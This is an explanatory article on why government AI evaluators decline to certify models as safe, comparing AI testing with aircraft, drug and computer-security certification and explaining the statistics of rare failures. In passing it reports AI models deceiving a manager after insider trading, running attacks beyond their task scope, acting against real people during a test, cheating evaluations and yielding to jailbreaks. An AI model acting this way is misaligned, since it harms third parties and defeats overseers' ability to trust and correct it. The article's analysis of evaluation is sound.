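# Why government evaluators decline to issue safety certificates for AI models

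## Who the government evaluators are and what they say their results mean

Government AI evaluators are state bodies that test AI models built by private companies. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, when connected to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best-known evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before their public release. Neither presents its results as a safety certificate, which is a formal statement by a responsible body that a named product meets a stated safety standard under stated conditions. In 2024 both warned in writing that a test result should not be read as a finding that a model is safe.

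### The two institutes

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The case for a state body was that most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, nobody outside could verify the results, and tests bearing on national security needed knowledge that only governments hold. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept the initials AISI.

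The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. In April 2024, it signed an agreement with AISI to test models jointly. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to CAISSI, but the evaluations on NIST's list appear under the two earlier names. They include an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). CAISI stopped publishing reports in 2026.

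*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, which AISI published on 9 February 2024, lists the institute's areas of testing. AISI tests for misuse by checking whether a model makes it meaningfully easier for someone to cause harm, especially with chemistry, biology or cyber-attacks. Its tests of autonomous systems examine whether a model can copy itself online, deceive people or build AI models more capable than itself. AISI also tests safeguards, the protections that developers add to stop harmful use.

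The remaining area, societal impacts, is broader than the word "safety" might suggest. In one early test, a model gave careers advice to a fictional teenager who liked French and history. It recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

By October 2026 AISI had also published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, whether they could break out of the isolated computers that evaluators run them on, and how often they cheat in evaluations. In 2024 it lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be.

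### How a pre-deployment test runs

A pre-deployment test takes place before the public can use the model, and much of the work comes before the evaluators see the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, posted on 24 October 2024, describes a form of preregistration. Before testing starts, staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules, the points of comparison and the kind of headline claim they expect to make, and have the plan and a draft report reviewed. They do this early because a release may be days or weeks away, which is too little time to design a careful experiment.

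The company then grants access. AISI asks for the version that will go on sale and also for a "helpful only" version, which will attempt requests that the public version would refuse, along with the ability to switch safeguards on and off. From there the post describes testing in tiers:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run and one to two weeks from start to report, and they serve to flag possible concerns.
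- Standard tests add manual work and some probing by experts. They follow when the light tests suggest a relevant jump in ability, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests bring in full expert teams and sometimes studies with human volunteers. They can take several weeks.

AISI called this an ideal end state that it was still working towards. It also left open how far results from lighter tests can substitute for results from more intensive ones. This matters because nobody would run the more intensive tests after a false negative in the lighter ones.

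The fullest public account of a test is the report that US AISI and UK AISI published in November 2024 on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. The two institutes ran separate tests across biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. Staff first tried preliminary versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the set-up that had held the model back. They adjusted prompts and software to fix these, then ran the full set and reviewed the results. Evaluators call this sort of adjustment elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time.

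In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent in a simple loop. The evaluators' software sent it a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model produced some reasoning and proposed a command. The software ran the command in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, and added the output to the record. This cycle repeated until the model finished or time ran out. The institutes also tested three models already on the market to judge how much the new one added to what people could already get.

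Scores were averages over a set of tasks, with a margin of one standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The institutes explained that this margin mainly reflects how much the average might have changed with a different sample of tasks. It does not account for the possibility that the tasks were the wrong kind, which matters to anyone who wants to treat a score as an assurance.

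The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release on 22 October. The public report followed in November, without the British findings on biology, which AISI chose not to publish.

### Capability, safeguard and propensity

Evaluators ask three different things of a model, and a good answer to one of them settles little about the others.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. For one such test, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

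A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model's protections stop harmful use. AISI's staff search for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, and record how long it takes to find one. DSIT's December 2025 release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that this time had increased roughly fortyfold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI still found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested.

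A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. For the 2023 summit, Apollo Research, a partner of AISI, set up a language model as a trader managing the share portfolio of a fictional company. The researchers told the model that insider trading is illegal, pressured it with messages about looming bankruptcy, and then gave it a tip about a coming merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and often denied to its "manager" that it had known about the merger. AISI added that a single example does not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

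### What the evaluators wrote in 2023 and 2024

AISI has declined to certify AI systems as safe since it was founded. In the founding paper, DSIT wrote that the institute's evaluations would not aim "to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and that the institute would hold no responsibility for release decisions. DSIT also wrote that evaluations might be unable to find the limits of what a system can do or to assure anyone that safeguards work, and that there "may be fundamental limitations" in their ability to assess risk at all. Later versions of this disclaimer tend to omit that doubt.

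AISI adopted this position as its own in its approach document of 9 February 2024. "The goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", it wrote, because safety testing was "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice". Its evaluations were therefore not comprehensive assessments, and it would not guarantee that its feedback to companies was accurate. AISI added that it "is not a regulator but provides a secondary check". The primary check was left to developers, whom the founding paper had already made responsible for devising and conducting safety testing.

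In its October 2024 "Early lessons" post, AISI gave its "sense" that the science "is too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. In the same sentence, AISI defended the tests as a critical spur to better safety work. Even without certifying systems, outside evaluators could check companies' claims, help them repair weak safeguards and keep governments informed.

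The disclaimer in the joint report of November 2024 is the most formal of these texts. US AISI and UK AISI placed it on the first page, before any results, and wrote that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a system, or any component of it, is "safe or appropriate for release". This goes further than the earlier wording, because an evaluator could decline to call a model safe and still say that releasing it would be reasonable, and the two institutes declined to say either. They described their tests as preliminary, as covering "a narrow set of domains", and as a partial picture at one moment, and they noted that an updated version of the model might produce different findings. They also wrote that judging the size and likelihood of a risk requires considering other factors, which they had not examined. Both institutes signed the report, so the disclaimer represents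 the American position as well as the British one.

These texts disclaim different things. The founding paper and the approach document state that the evaluations are not meant to declare systems safe. The "Early lessons" post concerns whether evaluators are able to do so, and its phrase "too nascent" suggests that this limit could be temporary. The joint disclaimer limits what a reader may infer from one set of results. Even if the science matured, certifying safety could still fall outside an institute's role.

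### Whether the position still holds

AISI does not always state that its results are not a judgement of a model's safety. Its April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview has no such statement, though it does describe the limits of the simulated networks. These had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not "say for sure" whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

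In its propensity evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that it tested before release, AISI came closer to the 2024 argument that the science is immature, though this model was much more capable than those of 2024. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covered the results in September. In simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said the main limitation was that the model might have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. It also wrote that a full assessment would require finding kinds of failure that no earlier model had shown, and called this "an urgent and open technical question".

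In December 2026 AISI reported on a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, built without any deliberate way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stated that AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) listed other caveats, including that no human or AI team responded to the intrusion and that a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber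 Security Centre, the UK government's cyber-defence body, warned against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

The joint disclaimer of 2024 was meant to stop readers from treating an unremarkable result as reassurance. Most of these 2026 caveats are meant to stop them from treating an alarming result as a forecast of real attacks. The older sentence may be missing from the Mythos post because few people would read a report of a complete network takeover as evidence that the model is safe, though AISI has not given this as a reason.

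The institute's role appears unchanged. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 says the institute's job is to "evaluate and understand the capabilities of frontier AI models". The report concerned agents that had acted against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own cyber tests. In December the institute's website still described it as a research organisation within DSIT.

Politicians also treat AISI as a technical adviser. In November a House of Commons committee recommended creating a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept. At the end of that month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's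 *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Certification requires a standard, among other things, but the announcement gave AISI no power to certify anyone against the new standards.

### The reasons the evaluators have given

The evaluators and their parent department have stated four reasons in their own name:

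- **Immature science.** AISI gave this reason in February and October 2024. The field has almost no settled standards of practice, and AISI does not think its methods can support confident assurance.
- **Partial coverage.** Both institutes gave it in the joint report. The tests reach a few domains, at one moment, on one version of a model.
- **No regulatory role.** DSIT wrote this into the founding paper and AISI repeated it in February 2024.
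- **No responsibility for release.** This also dates from the founding paper. The decision to release a model, and responsibility for that decision, stay with the company.

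## What a safety certificate requires in other fields

Aviation, medicine and computer security all have bodies that certify or approve products, and these bodies have had decades to work out what a certificate must contain. The schemes differ a good deal, but each depends on the same seven elements:

- a defined product, so that anyone can check whether the item on sale matches the one the certifier examined
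- a defined use, with the conditions under which the certificate holds
- a standard with a threshold, which sets how much risk is acceptable or how well the product must perform
- accepted tests, or other evidence that the certifier recognises as showing that the product meets the standard
- a body with the authority to grant or refuse the certificate
- monitoring once the product is in use
- a means of withdrawal if the product turns out to be unsafe

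The reasons AISI gave in 2024 correspond to some of these requirements. Its point that the science is immature concerns the standard and the tests, and its statement that it is not a regulator concerns authority.

### Aircraft type certificates

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an airliner before airlines can fly it. The United States Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019) requires the head of the FAA to issue a type certificate after finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the regulations and minimum standards. The FAA can run the necessary tests itself or make the manufacturer run them.

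A type certificate covers an aircraft design. The manufacturer needs a separate production certificate to build copies, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues after finding that the aircraft matches the certified design and is in a condition for safe operation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate*, the type certificate includes the aircraft's operating limitations as well as its design. The FAA has therefore made no finding about flight outside those limitations.

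For the aircraft's systems, the threshold depends on how bad a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which guides manufacturers on showing compliance, allows a "major" failure, such as one that significantly reduces safety margins, at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a "hazardous" failure, which might kill or seriously injure a small number of people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". This means it can happen at most about once in a billion flight hours, so rarely that nobody should expect it during the entire working life of all the aircraft of that type.

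The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that a severe accident happened about once in every million flight hours and that roughly 10% of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted system faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

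10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit applies to each catastrophic failure separately, and the FAA does not treat it as a target for the accident rate. The assumption of 100 failures was a convenience. The FAA has kept the resulting number because aircraft designed with it and the accompanying rules have had an acceptable safety record.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so manufacturers calculate the probability of a disaster from the failure rates of individual parts. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a disaster requires two faults. The first has a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring during a 2.5-hour flight. The second is a hidden fault that could go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, and it has a 1 in 250 chance of already being present. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in a billion chance of disaster. The FAA still marks this design as non-compliant,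 because the chance that a hidden fault of this kind is present should not exceed 1 in 1,000.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the faults are independent. A fire, a bird strike or a maintenance error could cause both, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for shared causes. It also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A calculation is generally not enough without engineering judgement and a justification of its assumptions.

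The FAA exempts escape equipment and emergency lighting from its general rule and does not ask for a probability. So many different events can lead to an evacuation that the agency has been unable to define suitable scenarios for assessing this equipment. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. A certifier can therefore do without an estimate of risk in some cases, provided it knows which features make a product safer.

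The manufacturer's duties continue after certification. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires it to report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. These include engine failures, fires caused by a system fault, and defects that interfere with control of the aircraft. Manufacturers of twin-engine aircraft approved for routes far from an airport must also report how often engines shut down in flight across the world fleet. The rate should be no higher than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for aircraft approved to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, and no higher than 0.01 for those approved to fly farther.

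### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a named indication, which is a particular disease or condition, often in a particular group of patients. The approval also covers the dose, the form of the drug and the way the company makes it. To market the same drug for a second disease, the company must provide evidence for that use too. Doctors can still prescribe the drug for uses the FDA has not approved.

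Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. A typical trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for the disease in question, rather than applying a single limit on harm like the one in aviation. It might therefore accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. Without a named indication, meaning the condition the drug is intended for, the FDA would have no particular benefit to weigh against the risks.

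Companies must report side effects that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days of learning about them. The FDA can require changes to the label or withdraw its approval.

### Common Criteria certificates for computer products

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The developer hires a laboratory to check the product against a written security specification. A national certification body oversees the work and publishes the result.

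The certificate applies to a fixed version of the product in a particular configuration. A document called a security target lists the threats the product should resist, the security functions it provides and the assumptions about the conditions in which people will use it. For example, the developer may assume that administrators are trustworthy or that the equipment stays in a locked room. The laboratory's findings may not hold if the buyer installs an update or moves the equipment somewhere less secure.

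The scheme has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators checked the developer's claims more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. A product with modest claims and a high level could offer less protection than one with broader claims and a lower level.

The Cyber Centre, which runs the scheme in Canada as part of the Communications Security Establishment, states that a certification is neither an endorsement of the product nor a warranty. It advises buyers to consider other factors as well when judging risk, such as the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

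The Cyber Centre's disclaimer sounds similar to the one in the joint US and UK report of 2024, but the Cyber Centre does certify that a product has met a named specification. The two AI institutes did not state that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had met one. A body can therefore certify a product while refusing to endorse it, provided there is a specification for the product to meet.

### Who certifies cars

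People often compare AI testing with car safety, but the US government does not approve each car model before it goes on sale. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, cited cars as an example of the government taking "an active role in deciding what is safe". It accurately described how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, but readers could wrongly conclude that the government also approves each model.

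American car makers certify their own vehicles and do not have to wait for a government test. NHTSA wrote in a letter that it "does not provide approvals of motor vehicles" and that manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA (2020) explained that the test procedures in the standards apply to its own compliance testing. A manufacturer does not have to design a car so that NHTSA can run those tests on it, and can therefore certify a car with an unusual design even if the tests would not work on it.

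NHTSA's own tests serve other purposes. Some check whether cars already on the market comply with the standards, and others produce the star ratings that help buyers compare cars. If a manufacturer discovers a safety defect or finds that a car does not meet a standard, it must conduct a recall, which means notifying NHTSA, owners and dealers and providing a remedy.

Car certification is therefore closer to the arrangement for AI than the comparison suggests, because in both cases the company decides that its product is ready for sale. The main difference is that car makers must certify that their cars meet binding federal standards, and the government can order a recall. AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in September 2026, and ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

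### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modified version of an earlier 737. The changes included new engines and a software function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The FAA (2020) found that incorrect data from a single sensor had activated MCAS, which could then push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it.

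The 737 MAX's certification failed most clearly in its testing and analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, reviewed that certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns. It then modified MCAS to act at low speeds too, which made a relatively mild function much more aggressive, but did not consistently update the safety analysis to match. The documents Boeing gave the FAA also did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function, so part of the evidence behind the certificate no longer described the aircraft Boeing was building.

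The analysis also relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would act immediately to correct the forces on the controls, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond that way. If engineers can rely on pilots to correct a failure in time, they can put it in a less severe category, which the ban on single catastrophic failures does not cover. Pilots also had little chance of recognising the problem, because the information about MCAS had been removed from the draft of their operating manual during certification.

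The FAA was also a weak certifier. It had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff acting on its behalf. Regulators around the world do this, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider the practice unsafe in itself, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing staff acting for the FAA.

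The standard was also to blame, but less so. The FAA followed its rules for modified aircraft, which allow a manufacturer to leave unaffected parts of the design out of a new assessment. The panel concluded that these rules work for separate changes but do not adequately address how changes add up and interact. It also warned that, as systems become more complex, compliance with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". The limit of one in a billion was not at fault, because the analysis had never properly compared the final version of MCAS with it.

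Monitoring and withdrawal worked, but late. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when satellite data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes. The order stopped flights without revoking the type certificate.

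The aircraft remained grounded until November 2020. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and this time delegated none of the compliance findings on MCAS. Boeing changed the software so that it uses both sensors, activates only once per event and always leaves the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft. US law now bars the FAA from delegating compliance findings on an airliner's critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

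### Which elements exist for AI models

The table compares the certification of an aircraft design with the position of a general-purpose AI model in the UK and the US in late 2026.

| Element | Aircraft design | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Defined product | A fixed design | Partly: evaluators test a particular version, which the company can later change |
| Defined use | Operating limitations | No: people use the same model for a very wide range of tasks |
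| Standard with a threshold | Limits on failures according to severity | No agreed standard for overall safety |
| Accepted tests | Flight tests and failure analysis | Partly: tests exist, but neither government accepts them as proof of safety |
| Body with authority | The FAA | No: AISI and CAISI cannot grant or refuse permission for a release |
| Monitoring | Mandatory reports of listed failures | Partly: companies and evaluators disclose some incidents, mostly by choice |
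| Withdrawal | The FAA can ground the aircraft | No certificate exists to withdraw, though companies can withdraw their own models |

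## From a test result to a judgement of safety

The FAA can use failure rates, operating limits and decades of safety records to connect an aircraft's design to the chance of an accident. AI evaluators have no comparable way to get from a model's score to the chance of harm, and better tests alone would not give them one. Evaluators can underestimate a model, either because they have not drawn out its full ability or because it behaves differently when it detects a test. But even if every score were accurate, a certifier who knew what the model can do would still have to work out what would happen if the company released it.

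### The chain from ability to harm

A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to harm. For example, a criminal might want a model's help to break into a company's network. The model must be able to do some useful part of the work, and the criminal must get it to do that work, which may mean getting past its refusals, the filters around it and the checks on who can open an account. The criminal then needs enough skill and patience to use what the model produces. The attack has to get through the company's defences, and if it does, the damage depends on how soon the company notices and whether it kept backups.

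A capability evaluation covers the model's ability and a safeguard evaluation its cooperation, but neither tests the criminal or the company.

A certifier could combine the steps by adding up the harm from many routes, where a route is one kind of harm that people could cause in one particular way. For a single year:

expected extra harm = sum over all routes of (A × M × U × S)

- A is the number of attempts that people make along the route.
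- M is the chance that the model helps with an attempt, despite its safeguards.
- U is the chance of success that this help adds, compared with what the same people could manage without the model.
- S is the size of the harm if an attempt succeeds.

The formula comes from comparing the harm with and without the model. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with its help. Without the model, the route causes A × p₀ × S of harm. Once the model is available, a share M of the attempts succeeds with probability p₁ and the rest with probability p₀, so the harm grows by A × M × (p₁ − p₀) × S, where p₁ − p₀ is U.

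This sum is a simplification. A model that makes an attack easy may lead people to try it who otherwise never would have, and for them the whole of p₁ counts as added harm. The sum also leaves out benefits, such as defenders using the same model to find and fix flaws first. But it can cover harm without a malicious user. For an AI agent that might do damage on its own, A is the number of opportunities it has to do so, M is how often it does, and U is the chance that nothing stops it. In this case, a propensity evaluation provides evidence about M.

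A capability score is evidence about U, not a term in the sum. The evidence is only partial because U also depends on who is using the model and what they are attacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary of two years of testing, warned that AISI's evaluations do not capture every factor behind the real-world impact of the abilities they measure. DSIT said when it released the report that it was not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today".

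### One score, four levels of risk

Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks in a cyber evaluation, and a successful break-in of the kind it could help with costs the victim £2 million. The table applies the calculation to that one route in four situations. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Attempts a year (A) | Chance the model helps (M) | Added chance of success (U) | Expected extra harm a year |
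|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted security firms have access | 5 | 0.9 | 0.02 | £180,000 |
| Public release with strong safeguards | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | £4 million |
| Anyone can download and modify the model | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.02 | £76 million |
| Anyone can download it, but most companies have fixed the flaws it exploits | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.002 | £7.6 million |

The model scores 60% in every row, but the expected harm varies more than 400-fold. A certifier who accepts up to £5 million a year in expected harm would approve the model in the first two situations and refuse it in the others.

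The certifier also needs a complete list of routes. A second, much rarer route might have two attempts a year, an even chance that the model helps, an added chance of success of 1 in 10,000, and damage of £100 billion. It would add £10 million a year in expected damage, more than twice the total for the public release with strong safeguards. If the added chance were 1 in 100,000, the route would add only £1 million, but no practical test could distinguish between the two chances.

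Evaluators can measure some of U by giving people a task and letting only some of them use a model. In one AISI study, non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result is much closer to a measure of risk than a quiz score is, but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the added chance of success depends on where people start. If 1% of people would have succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds raises that to about 4.5%, and if 20% would have succeeded, it raises that to 54%. Writing a feasible protocol is also only one step towards causing harm.

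### Why danger is easier to establish than safety

Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. One success would have been enough to prove that it could. If it had failed all ten times, AISI could not have been as confident that the model was incapable of it, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. The result would also apply only to that network and those tools.

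A claim that a model is safe covers every route to harm and every person who might use the model, including people with ideas the evaluators have not had. One counterexample refutes it. Likewise, a single universal jailbreak proves that safeguards can fail, but a team that finds none after a week of searching has shown only that it could not find one in that time.

A demonstration does not prove everything either. Without active defenders on the network, the Mythos test left open how often real attacks would succeed.

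Some negative results are also much stronger than others. Each route is a product, so if one factor is close to zero, the certifier can ignore the rest. If a model cannot do the easiest necessary part of an attack even with an expert guiding it, then U is close to zero and the number of criminals hardly matters. This was probably the best argument for the safety of older models, at least for the routes that evaluators had thought of.

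Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is becoming less useful for judging safety as models improve. In late 2023, AISI found that models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need at most a few years' experience. By 2025 the best models completed about half of them, and one had completed a task meant for experts with over ten years' experience. Once a model has a dangerous ability, any assurance has to come from its safeguards or from defences elsewhere, which are harder to measure.

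### What a clean record proves

Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If it fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

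p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who hear of an operation with no complications so far. It works for more than about 30 trials.

After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the model received a million requests like those tested each day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. Evaluators would need 3 million clean trials to lower this upper limit to one failure a day, and over a billion to lower it to one a year. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, however. If only 1 in 1,000 of the million daily requests were dangerous, the upper limit after the original test would be three failures a day.

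The true failure rate could be far below the limit, or even zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits of this kind, which people use to be conservative, can backfire when used in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several of them compounds the pessimism.

If ten routes are each tested 1,000 times without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the sum of their failure rates is about 0.3%, the same as for a single route. Adding the ten separate limits gives 3%, which is too high, because if the rates really added up to 3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about e⁻³⁰, or practically zero.

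### Attackers do not behave like random trials

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. But people who attack a model look for requests on which it fails rather than picking them at random, change their approach after a refusal, and reuse whatever works.

Suppose each new approach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards. A model could easily pass 1,000 trials without a failure, but someone who tries 1,000 different approaches has a 63% chance of finding one that works. That approach may then work almost every time, for that person and anyone they share it with, until the company notices and fixes the problem.

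The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrates how much attacks can change a result. When US AISI sent the model harmful requests directly, 98% of its responses got the lowest score on a five-point helpfulness scale. Under each of the four attacks for which US AISI broke down the scores, at least half of the responses got one of the two highest scores. A certifier who saw only the first figure would have badly underestimated how much the model could help someone who used these attacks.

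This problem is older than language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. An engineer can infer that a bridge will hold ordinary loads by testing it with a heavier one than it will ever carry, but software usually has no equivalent test. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that the same program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

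### How testing fares with very low failure rates

Even without attackers, testing can support only modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a period of perfect operation should give someone who has no other reason to trust a program. Assuming that failures occur at a constant average rate, they calculated that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

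t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the testers would need to have already watched it run that long without failing. If we count uses of a model instead of hours, 1,000 clean trials give about a 0.1% chance that the next million uses will all be clean.

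In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate in an aircraft system through black-box testing. In this kind of testing, which many evaluations of AI models also use, testers provide inputs and check the outputs without examining the program's inner workings. If a system had a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

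Fixing faults along the way does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six test programs to project how long it would take to remove enough faults to meet the same target. For one program, finding the last of the 23 faults would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

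A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, which arguably makes it much easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers can verify very low failure rates if a system receives few inputs in real use and they can feed it inputs much faster during testing. But they also noted that every answer has to be judged, and a computer program would have to do that for a billion answers.

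In the joint test, US AISI used another language model to grade responses from 1 to 5. US AISI tuned this grader using 50 responses that staff had also graded. Of those 50, the grader gave 32 the same score as staff did and three a score that differed by more than one point. This grader is accurate enough to find out whether an attack usually works, but not to establish a failure rate of one in a million, because its mistakes would vastly outnumber the failures.

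A good track record is also not enough to establish that a new model is safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all n previous projects. If we start with no other information and treat the projects as comparable, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, so the chance of failure is about 8%. Even 11/12 could be too high for a new AI model, because it may differ from its predecessors in the very abilities that concern a certifier.

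They were equally sceptical about relying on several imperfect layers. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would fail together only once in 10,000 attempts if their failures were independent. But in experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions tended to fail on the same inputs. An input that defeats one version is probably hard, so it is more likely to defeat the other. AI companies also combine layers of protection, such as training a model to refuse and using a second model to monitor it, and a certifier could not simply multiply the layers' failure rates.

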